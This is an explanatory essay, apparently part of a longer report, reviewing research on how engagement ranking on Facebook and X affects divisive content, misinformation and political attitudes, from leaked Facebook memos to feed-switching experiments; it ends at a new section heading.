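Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but research suggested that passively watching video was worse for them than talking to friends. The leaked memos also show a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, original posts by ordinary users had been declining for years, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. In tests in August 2018, time spent was down, as predicted, but the decline in comments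 had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved.

A newspaper has no friends on Facebook, so a comment under its post is not an interaction between friends. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) quotes a leaked document that explains how such a post could still score well under the formula. A user might reshare it, and the user's friends might then comment on it or reshare it again. Facebook's ranking predicted this "downstream MSI" and moved posts up accordingly. So although the change was supposed to favour friends over publishers, it gave publishers a strong reason to produce posts that people would reshare and argue about.

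### What publishers, parties and Facebook's own staff reported

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's head, complained to a Facebook official that the most divisive material was going viral while news videos and articles about animals or self-care struggled. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook had counted all these shares and comments as significant, they would have earned as many points as 870,000 likes, before multipliers. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

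Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, the researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 per cent, and attributed the rise to the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

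These accounts come from people with something to gain by blaming an algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party may prefer not to take responsibility for its own tone. The outside data are also inconclusive. The security firm Constella Intelligence found 43 per cent more insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but the count began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. In 2019 the tracking company NewsWhip found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. Nieman Lab pointed out that such articles might have risen regardless of the ranking.

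Facebook's own research is stronger because the company could change a weight and measure the effect. In November 2019 staff found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" reactions were more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content than on other posts about politics and health, according to a press report reproduced by Canal Meio. That finding is only a correlation, but *How Facebook Fills the Feed* recounts that such content spread less when Facebook lowered the weight of the angry reaction. The company later cut the weight to zero.

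Company researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In early tests, reducing the role of downstream MSI for posts about politics and health also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team responsible for the change, then proposed extending it to other content. According to her memo on the meeting with Zuckerberg, he was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact".

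An undated Facebook planning document argues for lifting the restriction to politics and health and covering all content, because the classifier that recognised political posts missed many of them in countries at high risk of violence. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Further changes made news less visible between 2021 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

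Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone answered the *Journal* report by saying that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. He was responding to a stronger claim than the documents make, since the staff memos are about what spread on Facebook, not the origin of political division. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, acknowledged to Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook has a team to limit the damage. Gizmodo, which published many of the documents, calls them fragmented, and they show what some employees measured and believed, but not always how.

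### Demoting posts that users called "bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes internal tests of what Facebook would lose by showing less harmful content. The article draws on a summary on Facebook's internal network and interviews with employees. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate that way, and tried two ways of demoting them.

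In the first test, users saw less of the objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls these visits sessions, and its executives watch the number closely. The summary described the results as good apart from the fall in sessions, which "motivated us to try a different approach". In the second test, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable material stayed in users' feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook adopted this version.

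Roose and colleagues do not say how much sessions or bad posts fell, so we can't weigh the stronger version's loss of sessions against its benefit. The fall in sessions may also have been temporary. In an earlier Facebook experiment, a feed with fewer quality penalties raised activity in the first month but lowered it after two years, and the stronger demotion might have done the reverse. The second test is evidence that a platform can remove some of this material without a measurable loss.

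Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to the newspaper had no power to make such decisions. Facebook also had reasons other than engagement for limiting proposed tools. Another tool would have demoted "hate bait", posts that follow the rules but provoke large numbers of hateful comments. Facebook restricted it to groups after its policy team found that a broader version would mainly affect right-wing publishers, according to two people with knowledge of the discussions. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of that work, disputed this account and said that a broader version could punish publishers for their followers' comments, or let opponents get a page demoted by spamming it.

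### How ranking changes what people see, and then what people make

The complaints from BuzzFeed and the Polish party describe a feedback loop in which the ranking determines which posts people see, and publishers and parties notice which posts did well and make more like them.

Germano and colleagues model the first part of the loop. Their readers want to know something that has a true answer, such as how beneficial a vaccine is. The readers' opinions and the positions of the news items both scatter evenly around the truth, so most are roughly right and a few are far off in either direction. The same steps then repeat for one reader after another:

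1. The reader sees the items in order of popularity and clicks on one. Items near the top have a better chance, and most readers favour items on their own side of the question.
2. The reader may then "highlight" the item, which means liking or sharing it. Readers do this only if the item is close to their own opinion, and readers with extreme opinions do it more often.
3. The platform adds 1 to the item's popularity for the click, plus a further η if the reader highlighted it, and updates the order for the next reader.

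In the simplest version of the model, the chance that a reader is willing to highlight anything is 1 − e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance of the reader's opinion from the middle in standard deviations. That gives 12 per cent at half a standard deviation and 86 per cent at two. In the long run, the clicks that go to items at position y are then roughly proportional to

(1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is how common such items are and μ(y) is how many highlights they get per click. When η is zero, people mostly read items near the truth because most items are there. As η grows, μ(y) matters more, and it is highest for items some way out on either side.

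Suppose that 2 of every 100 people who click on a moderate article share it, and that 10 of every 100 share an extreme one. After 100 clicks each, the two articles have the same popularity if shares aren't counted. If each share counts as much as 30 clicks (η = 30), the moderate article has a popularity of 160 and the extreme one 400. The extreme article moves up the list, where it gets more clicks and therefore more shares.

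Germano and colleagues prove that a higher η increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. The proof uses an approximation that their simulations support. They measure misinformation as the average distance between what people read and the truth, and polarisation as the distance between what the two sides read. In a simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. They suggest taxing platforms for each like or share, which would make a high η less profitable without requiring anyone to judge which posts are false.

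These results depend on the assumption that readers with extreme views highlight more. If all readers are equally willing to highlight, items near the truth rank highest, because most readers are near the truth. Engagement still rises with η, but misinformation falls from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3. Germano and colleagues cite data on 10 million American Facebook users in which people at the political extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political news, with no such pattern for sport or entertainment. A heavy weight on sharing may therefore help people find good recipes but also bad political news. Facebook's 2021 decision to lower these weights specifically for political posts fits this result.

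They also used surveys to look for the effect of the 2018 change. In Italy, they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, in 26,558 interviews from June 2017 to June 2018. After the change, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely, relative to the others, to place themselves outside the political centre, from an average of 36 per cent. The difference appeared from the third month. Affective polarisation, the difference in warmth towards one's own side and the other, rose by about 0.12 standard deviations. (The article's text gives 0.9, but this is inconsistent with its table.) In American surveys from 2016 to 2019, Facebook users became 4 to 7 points more likely than users of other social media to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from an average of 19 per cent.

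I would not lean heavily on these figures.

The Italian surveys did not ask about Facebook itself, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. Leaving out the months before the vote makes the estimates larger, but the campaign and its result may have had longer-lasting effects.

The model's supply of news items is fixed, so it covers only what people see. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, considers how ranking affects this supply. Engagement ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn from this what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. Clementson argues that this is why short experiments can find little effect on individual users' beliefs even if ranking does serious damage to the whole supply.

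An experiment could miss the damage. For example, suppose half of a party's posts are negative and ranking doubles the odds that a post someone sees is negative. The party notices and makes 80 per cent of its posts negative, as the Polish party said it had.

| | Negative share, chronological feed | Negative share, ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the party adapts | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
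| After the party adapts | 80% | 89% | 9 points |

Researchers who compared the two feeds after the party had adapted would conclude that ranking adds 9 points, when it has added 39 to the original 50 per cent. The measured effect has shrunk because users in the chronological group now get the more negative posts too. Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure how large this effect is. To measure it, researchers would need to change the ranking for a whole country or community and observe what people post.

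### Replacing the ranked feed in 2020

The experiments Clementson has in mind took place around the 2020 US election. Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a team of 17 academics who worked with researchers at Meta. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they published. Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

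*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the main experiment, in which a random group of consenting users got a chronological feed while the others kept the ranked one. It ran on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The participants were American adults who had answered an invitation at the top of their feeds. Only 1.3 per cent of those who saw the Facebook invitation agreed to take part, and they were heavy users, so the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the wider population.

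People with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook each day than the average American user. People with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more than the average user, which is about 21 per cent less than the ranked group. (Iyer misreads the 73 per cent figure as the size of this reduction.) The chronological group also liked, commented and reshared less, and moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube.

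The chronological feed made some kinds of content more common and others less so:

| Kind of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change on Facebook | Average share of Instagram feed | Change on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The share of uncivil content was about 1.75 times as high in Facebook's ranked feed as in the chronological feed, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources was only about 0.6 times as high. Whether ranking seems to make the feed worse therefore depends on which kind of content is considered. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to their time on Facebook, the chronological group saw less than half as many uncivil posts as the ranked group, and about a third more posts from untrustworthy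 sources.

A likely explanation is that the ranked feed's engagement predictions favoured heated posts while its quality penalties limited the reach of unreliable publishers, though the experiment can't separate the two effects. The decrease in incivility did not appear on Instagram, and Twitter's chronological group had a slightly higher rate of abusive posts.

After three months, Guess and colleagues found that these changes had no significant effect on affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge, other key attitudes or turnout. They had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation.

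Two companion experiments on Facebook made narrower changes. In the first, researchers removed all reshared posts from participants' feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6 per cent and political news by more than half, while time on Facebook dropped by only about 5 per cent compared with the ranked feed. Participants also learned less about the news, because reshares carry more content from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. In the second, researchers cut content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third, which also reduced uncivil content and misinformation. Neither experiment had a measurable effect on polarisation.

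The reshare experiment was closer to what Facebook's staff had proposed than the chronological feed experiment was. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that a chronological feed was the wrong alternative to test. Stepanov's team wanted to keep the ranked feed and change how much it rewarded long chains of reshares, and no experiment in the project tested that.

The null results have several possible explanations. Stroud and Tucker suggested that three months may be too short, that the platforms had already been around for years, or that people get political information from many other sources. Participants with a chronological feed also still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, so ranking continued to influence what they saw. Early exposure to a ranked feed may also have lasting effects, so that switching it off later changes little. PsyPost's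 *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that researchers studying X raised this possibility. The results are good evidence that switching one person to a chronological feed for a few months won't make that person noticeably less polarised, but weak evidence about how ranking has affected political debate since 2018.

### The dispute over the emergency measures

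The ranked feed in the experiment differed from Facebook's usual one. A few days after the election, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to the company's secret quality scores for news publishers, as Roose and colleagues reported that month. The change made mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

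In September 2024 a group of researchers raised the problem in a letter to *Science*, which had published the experiment (Tech Policy Press, *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*). In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) count 63 such emergency changes during the study, none of which Guess and colleagues had reported. Using a separate Meta dataset of views of news links from more than a thousand outlets, they find that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24 per cent lower from election day to early March 2021 than before. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the ranked feed's apparent advantage, and that readers could wrongly infer that Facebook's ordinary feed protects people from misinformation.

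The ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower than the chronological feed's. If the measures reduced the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the study, it would still have been about 22 per cent lower than the chronological feed's without them. If they did so only from election day, for the last 51 of the study's 91 days, it would have been about 32 per cent lower. On these numbers, the critique reduces the ranked feed's advantage but does not reverse it. However, the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

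Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the control feed changed during the experiment. Their critique matters less for the null results on attitudes, although a comparison with Facebook's ordinary feed might have changed those too. Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, but platforms do not have to register algorithm changes, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effect they had.

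## X: the algorithmic feed compared with the chronological feed

In 2023 and 2024, X users could switch between the default "For You" tab, which was ranked, and the chronological "Following" tab, so researchers could compare the two feeds on real users. They didn't need the company's cooperation, which the Meta experiment had depended on.

These researchers measured hostility, political opinions, personal values and the quality of news. None of them counted posts that break a policy on harmful content, and their measures can't substitute for such a count. An insult aimed at the other party is hostile, but many partisans want to read it. A calm defence of strict immigration rules may clash with a reader's values without harming anyone. A friendly post that recommends a fake cancer cure needn't be hostile or unwelcome, but it could do more harm than either of the other posts.

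### Angrier posts, and political posts that users valued less

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 American users in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's algorithmic feed, covering the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed.

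Participants then rated the twenty or so posts, with the two feeds mixed in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see similar posts on Twitter. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to a political out-group (the other side) and whether the post made them feel better or worse about each side.

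| What participants rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all posts | +0.27 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
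| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The differences are measured in standard deviations of the same rating in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of +0.47 would put the average rating for the ranked feed above 68 per cent of those for the chronological feed, and −0.17 would put it below 57 per cent of them. So the ranked feed was a good deal angrier, but it had a small effect on how people felt about their opponents.

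Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, including happiness (+0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and calmer, because platforms test their ranking for whether users come back. Participants' own politics may have influenced their judgements of what an author was expressing, but labels from the language model GPT-4 showed a similar pattern.

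The last two rows of the table show that users liked the ranked feed's posts slightly more than the chronological feed's overall, but liked its political posts less. The overall advantage must therefore come from the non-political posts or from the mix of political and non-political posts. A platform that tracked only average satisfaction would see a small improvement and miss the lower satisfaction with political posts.

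The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty posts in a row is not much like scrolling. The −0.17 figure measures reactions seconds after reading a post, so it doesn't show that anyone's opinion of the other party was lower the next day.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see posts like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not. They then kept the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. These posts expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and were less partisan and less hostile.

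However, nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from the opposing side's posts. The new feed showed readers fewer posts from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side, but about as many attacks on the other side as before. Readers' feelings towards the two sides did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

Suppose that 4 of the 20 posts attack the reader's side, 4 attack the other side and 12 attack nobody. Ten posts drawn at random would include 2 attacks of each kind on average. The reader rejects the attacks on their own side and likes the other 16 posts equally. If the feed instead draws ten posts at random from those 16, the average number of attacks falls from 4 to 2.5, but all of them target the other side, so attacks on that side rise from 2 to 2.5.

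One possible remedy is to break ties in favour of posts that attack nobody. In the example, peaceful posts would then fill all ten places, since there are 12 of them. Milli and colleagues tried a version of this and found that it greatly reduced hostile posts without adding like-minded ones. This approach requires the platform to decide for itself that hostility is bad, because ranking by users' answers removes only the hostility that users dislike.

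This was an exploratory test on a pool of twenty posts, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform can choose from thousands of posts, which may include civil ones from the other side that users would welcome. Earlier research on Facebook, which Milli and colleagues cite, found the reverse pattern for race and religion, with engagement ranking favouring people's own group more than ranking by stated preference did.

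The survey's results also depend heavily on whether users answer with what they actually want or what they would ideally want, and the question "Do you want to be shown tweets like this?" could draw either answer. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* distinguishes these two kinds of preference. Its results suggest that people enjoy recommendations based on their actual preferences more and are more likely to choose them. But they feel their time was better spent with recommendations based on their ideal preferences, and are more willing to pay for such a service and use it again.

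### Switching the ranking on, and switching it off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from the summer of 2023, whereas Milli and colleagues took a snapshot. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users of X, of whom 4,965 finished the study. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. About 85 per cent said afterwards that they had mostly or always done so.

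This design contains two experiments, each comparing people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the feed they started with. The first covers people who began on the chronological feed and measures the effect of switching the ranking on. The second covers people who began on the ranked feed and measures the effect of switching it off.

| Outcome (standard deviations) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
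|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the ranking off produced no statistically significant changes. Switching it on had statistically significant effects on everything in the table except the last row. In raw figures, 41 per cent of people who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

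Switching off the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect, and a lack of data doesn't explain this, because three times as many people took part in that half of the study as in the other. The published figures imply a 95 per cent range of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect on combined attitudes, so the experiment would have detected the reversal of a 0.12 shift.

Milli and colleagues found that ranked posts worsened people's feelings about the other side, while Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation after seven weeks. The two results are compatible if reactions to single posts fade. Feelings about parties are also harder to change than views on a current war or criminal case, because people have held their party loyalties for decades. However, a separate experiment that re-ranked hostile posts on X did change affective polarisation.

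Becoming more conservative isn't a harm, any more than becoming more liberal would be, and Gauthier and colleagues did not score posts for hostility or falsehood. But their experiment adds evidence that a feed can continue to influence people after they stop using it, which also bears on how researchers should measure exposure to harmful material.

### How the ranked feed changes the chronological one

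To explain the difference between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts of both feeds for several hundred participants. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27 per cent of the ranked posts and 22 per cent of the chronological ones. News organisations wrote 11 per cent of the ranked posts and 27 per cent of the chronological ones. The ranked feed also leaned further to the right. Among political posts shown to Democrats, 9.3 per cent were conservative in the ranked feed and 5.4 per cent in the chronological one.

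People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow some of the accounts they saw there, especially conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. By the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent, higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This implies shares of about 24 and 15 per cent respectively.

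An experiment that switches a ranking off can understate the ranking's effect if users have already followed accounts it recommended. Suppose a new user's chronological feed would contain 15 per cent activist posts and the ranked feed 26 per cent. After the user has spent some months following the ranked feed's recommendations, the chronological feed contains 24 per cent. Switching off the ranking then lowers the user's exposure by 2 points, although the ranking has raised it by 11. This could partly explain the Meta experiment's null results, though it may fit Facebook less well, since many people's Facebook friends are people they know offline and would have added without a recommendation.

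This account of X calls for some caution because the participants who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. They were older, better educated and keener on news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey missed. Most of those who began on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked feed before, so the study did not isolate the effect of seeing it for the first time.

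The finding on followed accounts also rests on small numbers. In this half of the study, 556 people let the researchers see whom they followed. About 8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed followed any conservative account, against 11.7 per cent of those who moved to the ranked feed, a difference of roughly ten people. Others who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, which this count would not show. Opinions of Zelensky shifted by twice as many percentage points, so new follows are unlikely to be the only way the feed changed people's views, especially as those who moved were still reading the ranked feed when they answered the survey. To test this directly, researchers would have to switch the ranking on for people and later off again, to see whether their opinions moved back.

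Even with these doubts, the finding complicates every study that uses the chronological feed as a baseline. The share of conservative posts differed between the two feeds by less than 3 percentage points, while the chronological feed shifted by 9 points in seven weeks. That second estimate is imprecise (the 95 per cent range runs from 2.6 to 15.5) and classifies posts by author, not content. A researcher who compares the two feeds of a long-standing user therefore misses whatever the ranking has already added to both. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study. If the ranked feed led their participants to follow angrier accounts, its true effect on anger is larger than 0.47.

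The chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post often, including news organisations that post all day. If the ranked feed shows less news, part of the difference is probably due to this bias rather than to the ranked feed demoting news. The chronological feed also leaves out posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a comparison of the two tabs combines the effect of adding those posts with the effect of reordering posts from accounts the user already follows.

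### Posts that clash with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked only at posts from followed accounts and examined which of them reached the ranked feed. They recruited 715 American participants in September and October 2024 to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. The participants filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and independence of thought. A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed.

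People mostly follow accounts that share their values. The average correlation between a person's values and those in the posts of followed accounts was 0.30. The average correlation between a person's values and those X amplified was −0.15, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. These results suggest that the ranking ran against Democrats' values and was close to neutral for Republicans'. Participants, however, thought that X amplified values slightly closer to their own than to the opposite.

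The correlation compares two rankings of the same values, the person's and X's:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's place in one ranking and its place in the other. The result is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. Of the study's four broad groups of values, X amplified conservation (tradition, conformity, security) most, followed by openness to change, self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (care for other people and for nature). For example, Anna ranks self-transcendence first, then openness, conservation and self-enhancement, so her correlation with X's order is −0.4. Ben ranks conservation first, then self-transcendence, openness and self-enhancement, so his is +0.4.

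X does not have to treat Anna and Ben differently to produce these results. Epstein and colleagues appear to have estimated how X ranks posts from all their participants' feeds together. The gap between the parties could therefore arise because X boosts posts about tradition and security for everyone, and Republicans care more about tradition and security. That would fit Gauthier and colleagues' finding that the ranked feed showed more conservative posts to both parties.

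A post that clashes with a user's values is not necessarily hostile or harmful. The values that X amplified most were following rules, security in society and tradition. Reading about these values probably doesn't harm a user who doesn't share them, and might do them some good. The finding supports a complaint about whose tastes the feed serves, but it doesn't by itself show that the feed is unsafe.

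Epstein and colleagues suggest an explanation based on replies. Users' likes and reposts correlated with their values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 for the two parties. Replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.07 for Democrats and +0.06 for Republicans. People seem to reply partly to argue. If the ranking treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it shows the person more posts like the one that angered them, and they reply again.

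The study's finding about disagreement applies to replies, which made up only 6.8 per cent of participants' engagement. The paper does not show that people engage more in general with posts they disagree with, although Stanford HAI's summary claimed this and Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* repeats the claim. Replies matter because of their weight, which was 27 times that of a like in the code X published in 2023. If all other engagement consisted of likes, and the predictions matched people's behaviour, replies would supply about two thirds of the score. With the tenfold ratio of August 2026, they would supply about 42 per cent.

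The evidence for the reply explanation is thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 participants in a single day. If 6.8 per cent were replies, there were about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has since backed this claim, however. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that the predictor of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" in the feed and that the company knew it. According to Bier, X multiplied the predictor by 15 for friends' posts in July 2026, and ragebait fell by an "order of magnitude". The size of the drop is uncertain because Bier had run the product and 404 Media's report gives no supporting data. But his admission that angry replies brought people more of the same is more believable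 because it is unflattering to X.

Press reports from that month describe similar changes. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was giving priority to posts from people who follow each other, and *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) described a boost for replies among friends. The results of all three studies therefore apply to an older version of the feed. Someone who repeated the studies today might find less anger, but nobody outside X has yet checked.

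Another response is to rank by values directly. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set how much weight a feed should give to each value. The resulting feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones. Such feeds might also bring back the side effect that Milli and colleagues found when they ranked by stated preference. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything agrees with a person's values would be "very scary", but guessed that many people value seeing a range of views.

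### Better news, and less of it

In one audit from the same period, the ranked feed looked healthier than the chronological feed. For *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension in late 2023 to keep 243 American users on one feed for a week and on the other feed for the next. Links to news sites appeared in 0.94 per cent of posts in the ranked week and 3.26 per cent in the chronological week. The sites in the ranked week were less extreme and matched the user's own politics less closely, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

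The difference in extremity was small, at 1.2 points on a scale where *The New York Times* scores 8 and the right-wing outlet Newsmax scores 21. The difference in reliability was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes the ranked news as "slightly more reliable".

These results are compatible with the angrier feed that Milli and colleagues found, because the two teams looked at different posts. Wang and colleagues rated news sites, which appeared in about 1 in 100 posts in the ranked feed, so their measure excludes an activist's furious post with no link. Gauthier and colleagues' figures suggest this gap is important, since the ranked feed gave activists more space and cut news organisations' space by more than half. A feed can carry milder news and still be more hostile if most of its political posts come from people who don't link to news.

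The audit also found that participants loaded about 709 more posts in the ranked week than in the chronological week, and made about 20 more likes, comments and reposts. Based on the total number of posts in the study, that is roughly 1,500 posts per person in the ranked week, compared with 800 in the chronological week. So even if hostile posts were equally common in both feeds, people would have seen nearly twice as many in the ranked week. They were no more satisfied with the ranked week, rating it 3.21 out of 5 and the chronological week 3.23. Both ratings were below the 3.38 for an ordinary week, perhaps because people like to move between the two feeds.

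During that ordinary week, participants loaded two thirds of their posts from parts of X outside both feeds, such as profile pages and the Explore page. This is a limit of all the research on X's feeds, because an account of harmful exposure that covers only the home feed could miss most of what a user reads.

### Replies and misinformation

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) used a simulation to study misinformation on X. They rebuilt the 2023 ranking formula and trained it on posts about the 2024 US election from a collection of 40 million. They called a post low-credibility if all the news sites it linked to were on a list of unreliable publishers, and high-credibility if all were on a list of mainstream ones. Only 2.2 per cent of the posts received either label.

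On the real platform, low-credibility posts received on average about a third as many views as high-credibility ones, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. This doesn't show that the ranking holds misinformation back, because Li and Gao had no chronological baseline, and established news outlets would probably get more views under any system. Their argument is about a smaller effect. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 per cent of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46 per cent on high-credibility posts. Low-credibility posts relied more on reposts, which take a single click. Since the formula adds all engagement together, a post can make up for a lack of replies with enough quick reactions.

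Li and Gao propose to stop this by multiplying the usual score by a gate:

new score = usual score × σ((S − θ) / s)

S is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is a threshold, s sets how sharply the gate opens, and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A post whose S equals θ keeps half its score, and one far below θ loses nearly all of it. In the simulation, a θ of 2 cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by about 8 per cent and hardly changed the posts at the top of the ranking. The gate distinguishes poorly between individual posts, since 47 per cent of high-credibility posts fell below the threshold, compared with 63 per cent of low-credibility ones. The simulation also holds users' behaviour fixed, so it can't show how publishers would respond to the new rule.

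The proposal depends on treating replies as "thoughtful" engagement, because a reply requires someone to read a post and write something. Epstein and colleagues' results and Bier's account suggest that some replies are angry and bring more provocation into the feed. Li and Gao's own data give little reason to expect the gate to catch these replies, because posts with a lot of angry or disgusted language drew almost the same balance of replies and quick reactions as posts with very little.

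A platform may therefore have to choose between reducing ragebait and reducing misinformation. When Li and Gao halved the weight on replies, low-credibility posts gained slightly on high-credibility ones, by 1.5 views on a scale where a typical post gets about 100. X's actual cut in 2026, from 13.5 to 5, made no detectable difference in the simulation. If replies were the main source of ragebait, lowering their weight would be well worth such a small increase in misinformation. Raising their weight, or adding the gate, would favour both posts from reliable publishers and posts that start fights.

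## What less toxic content costs a platform in engagement

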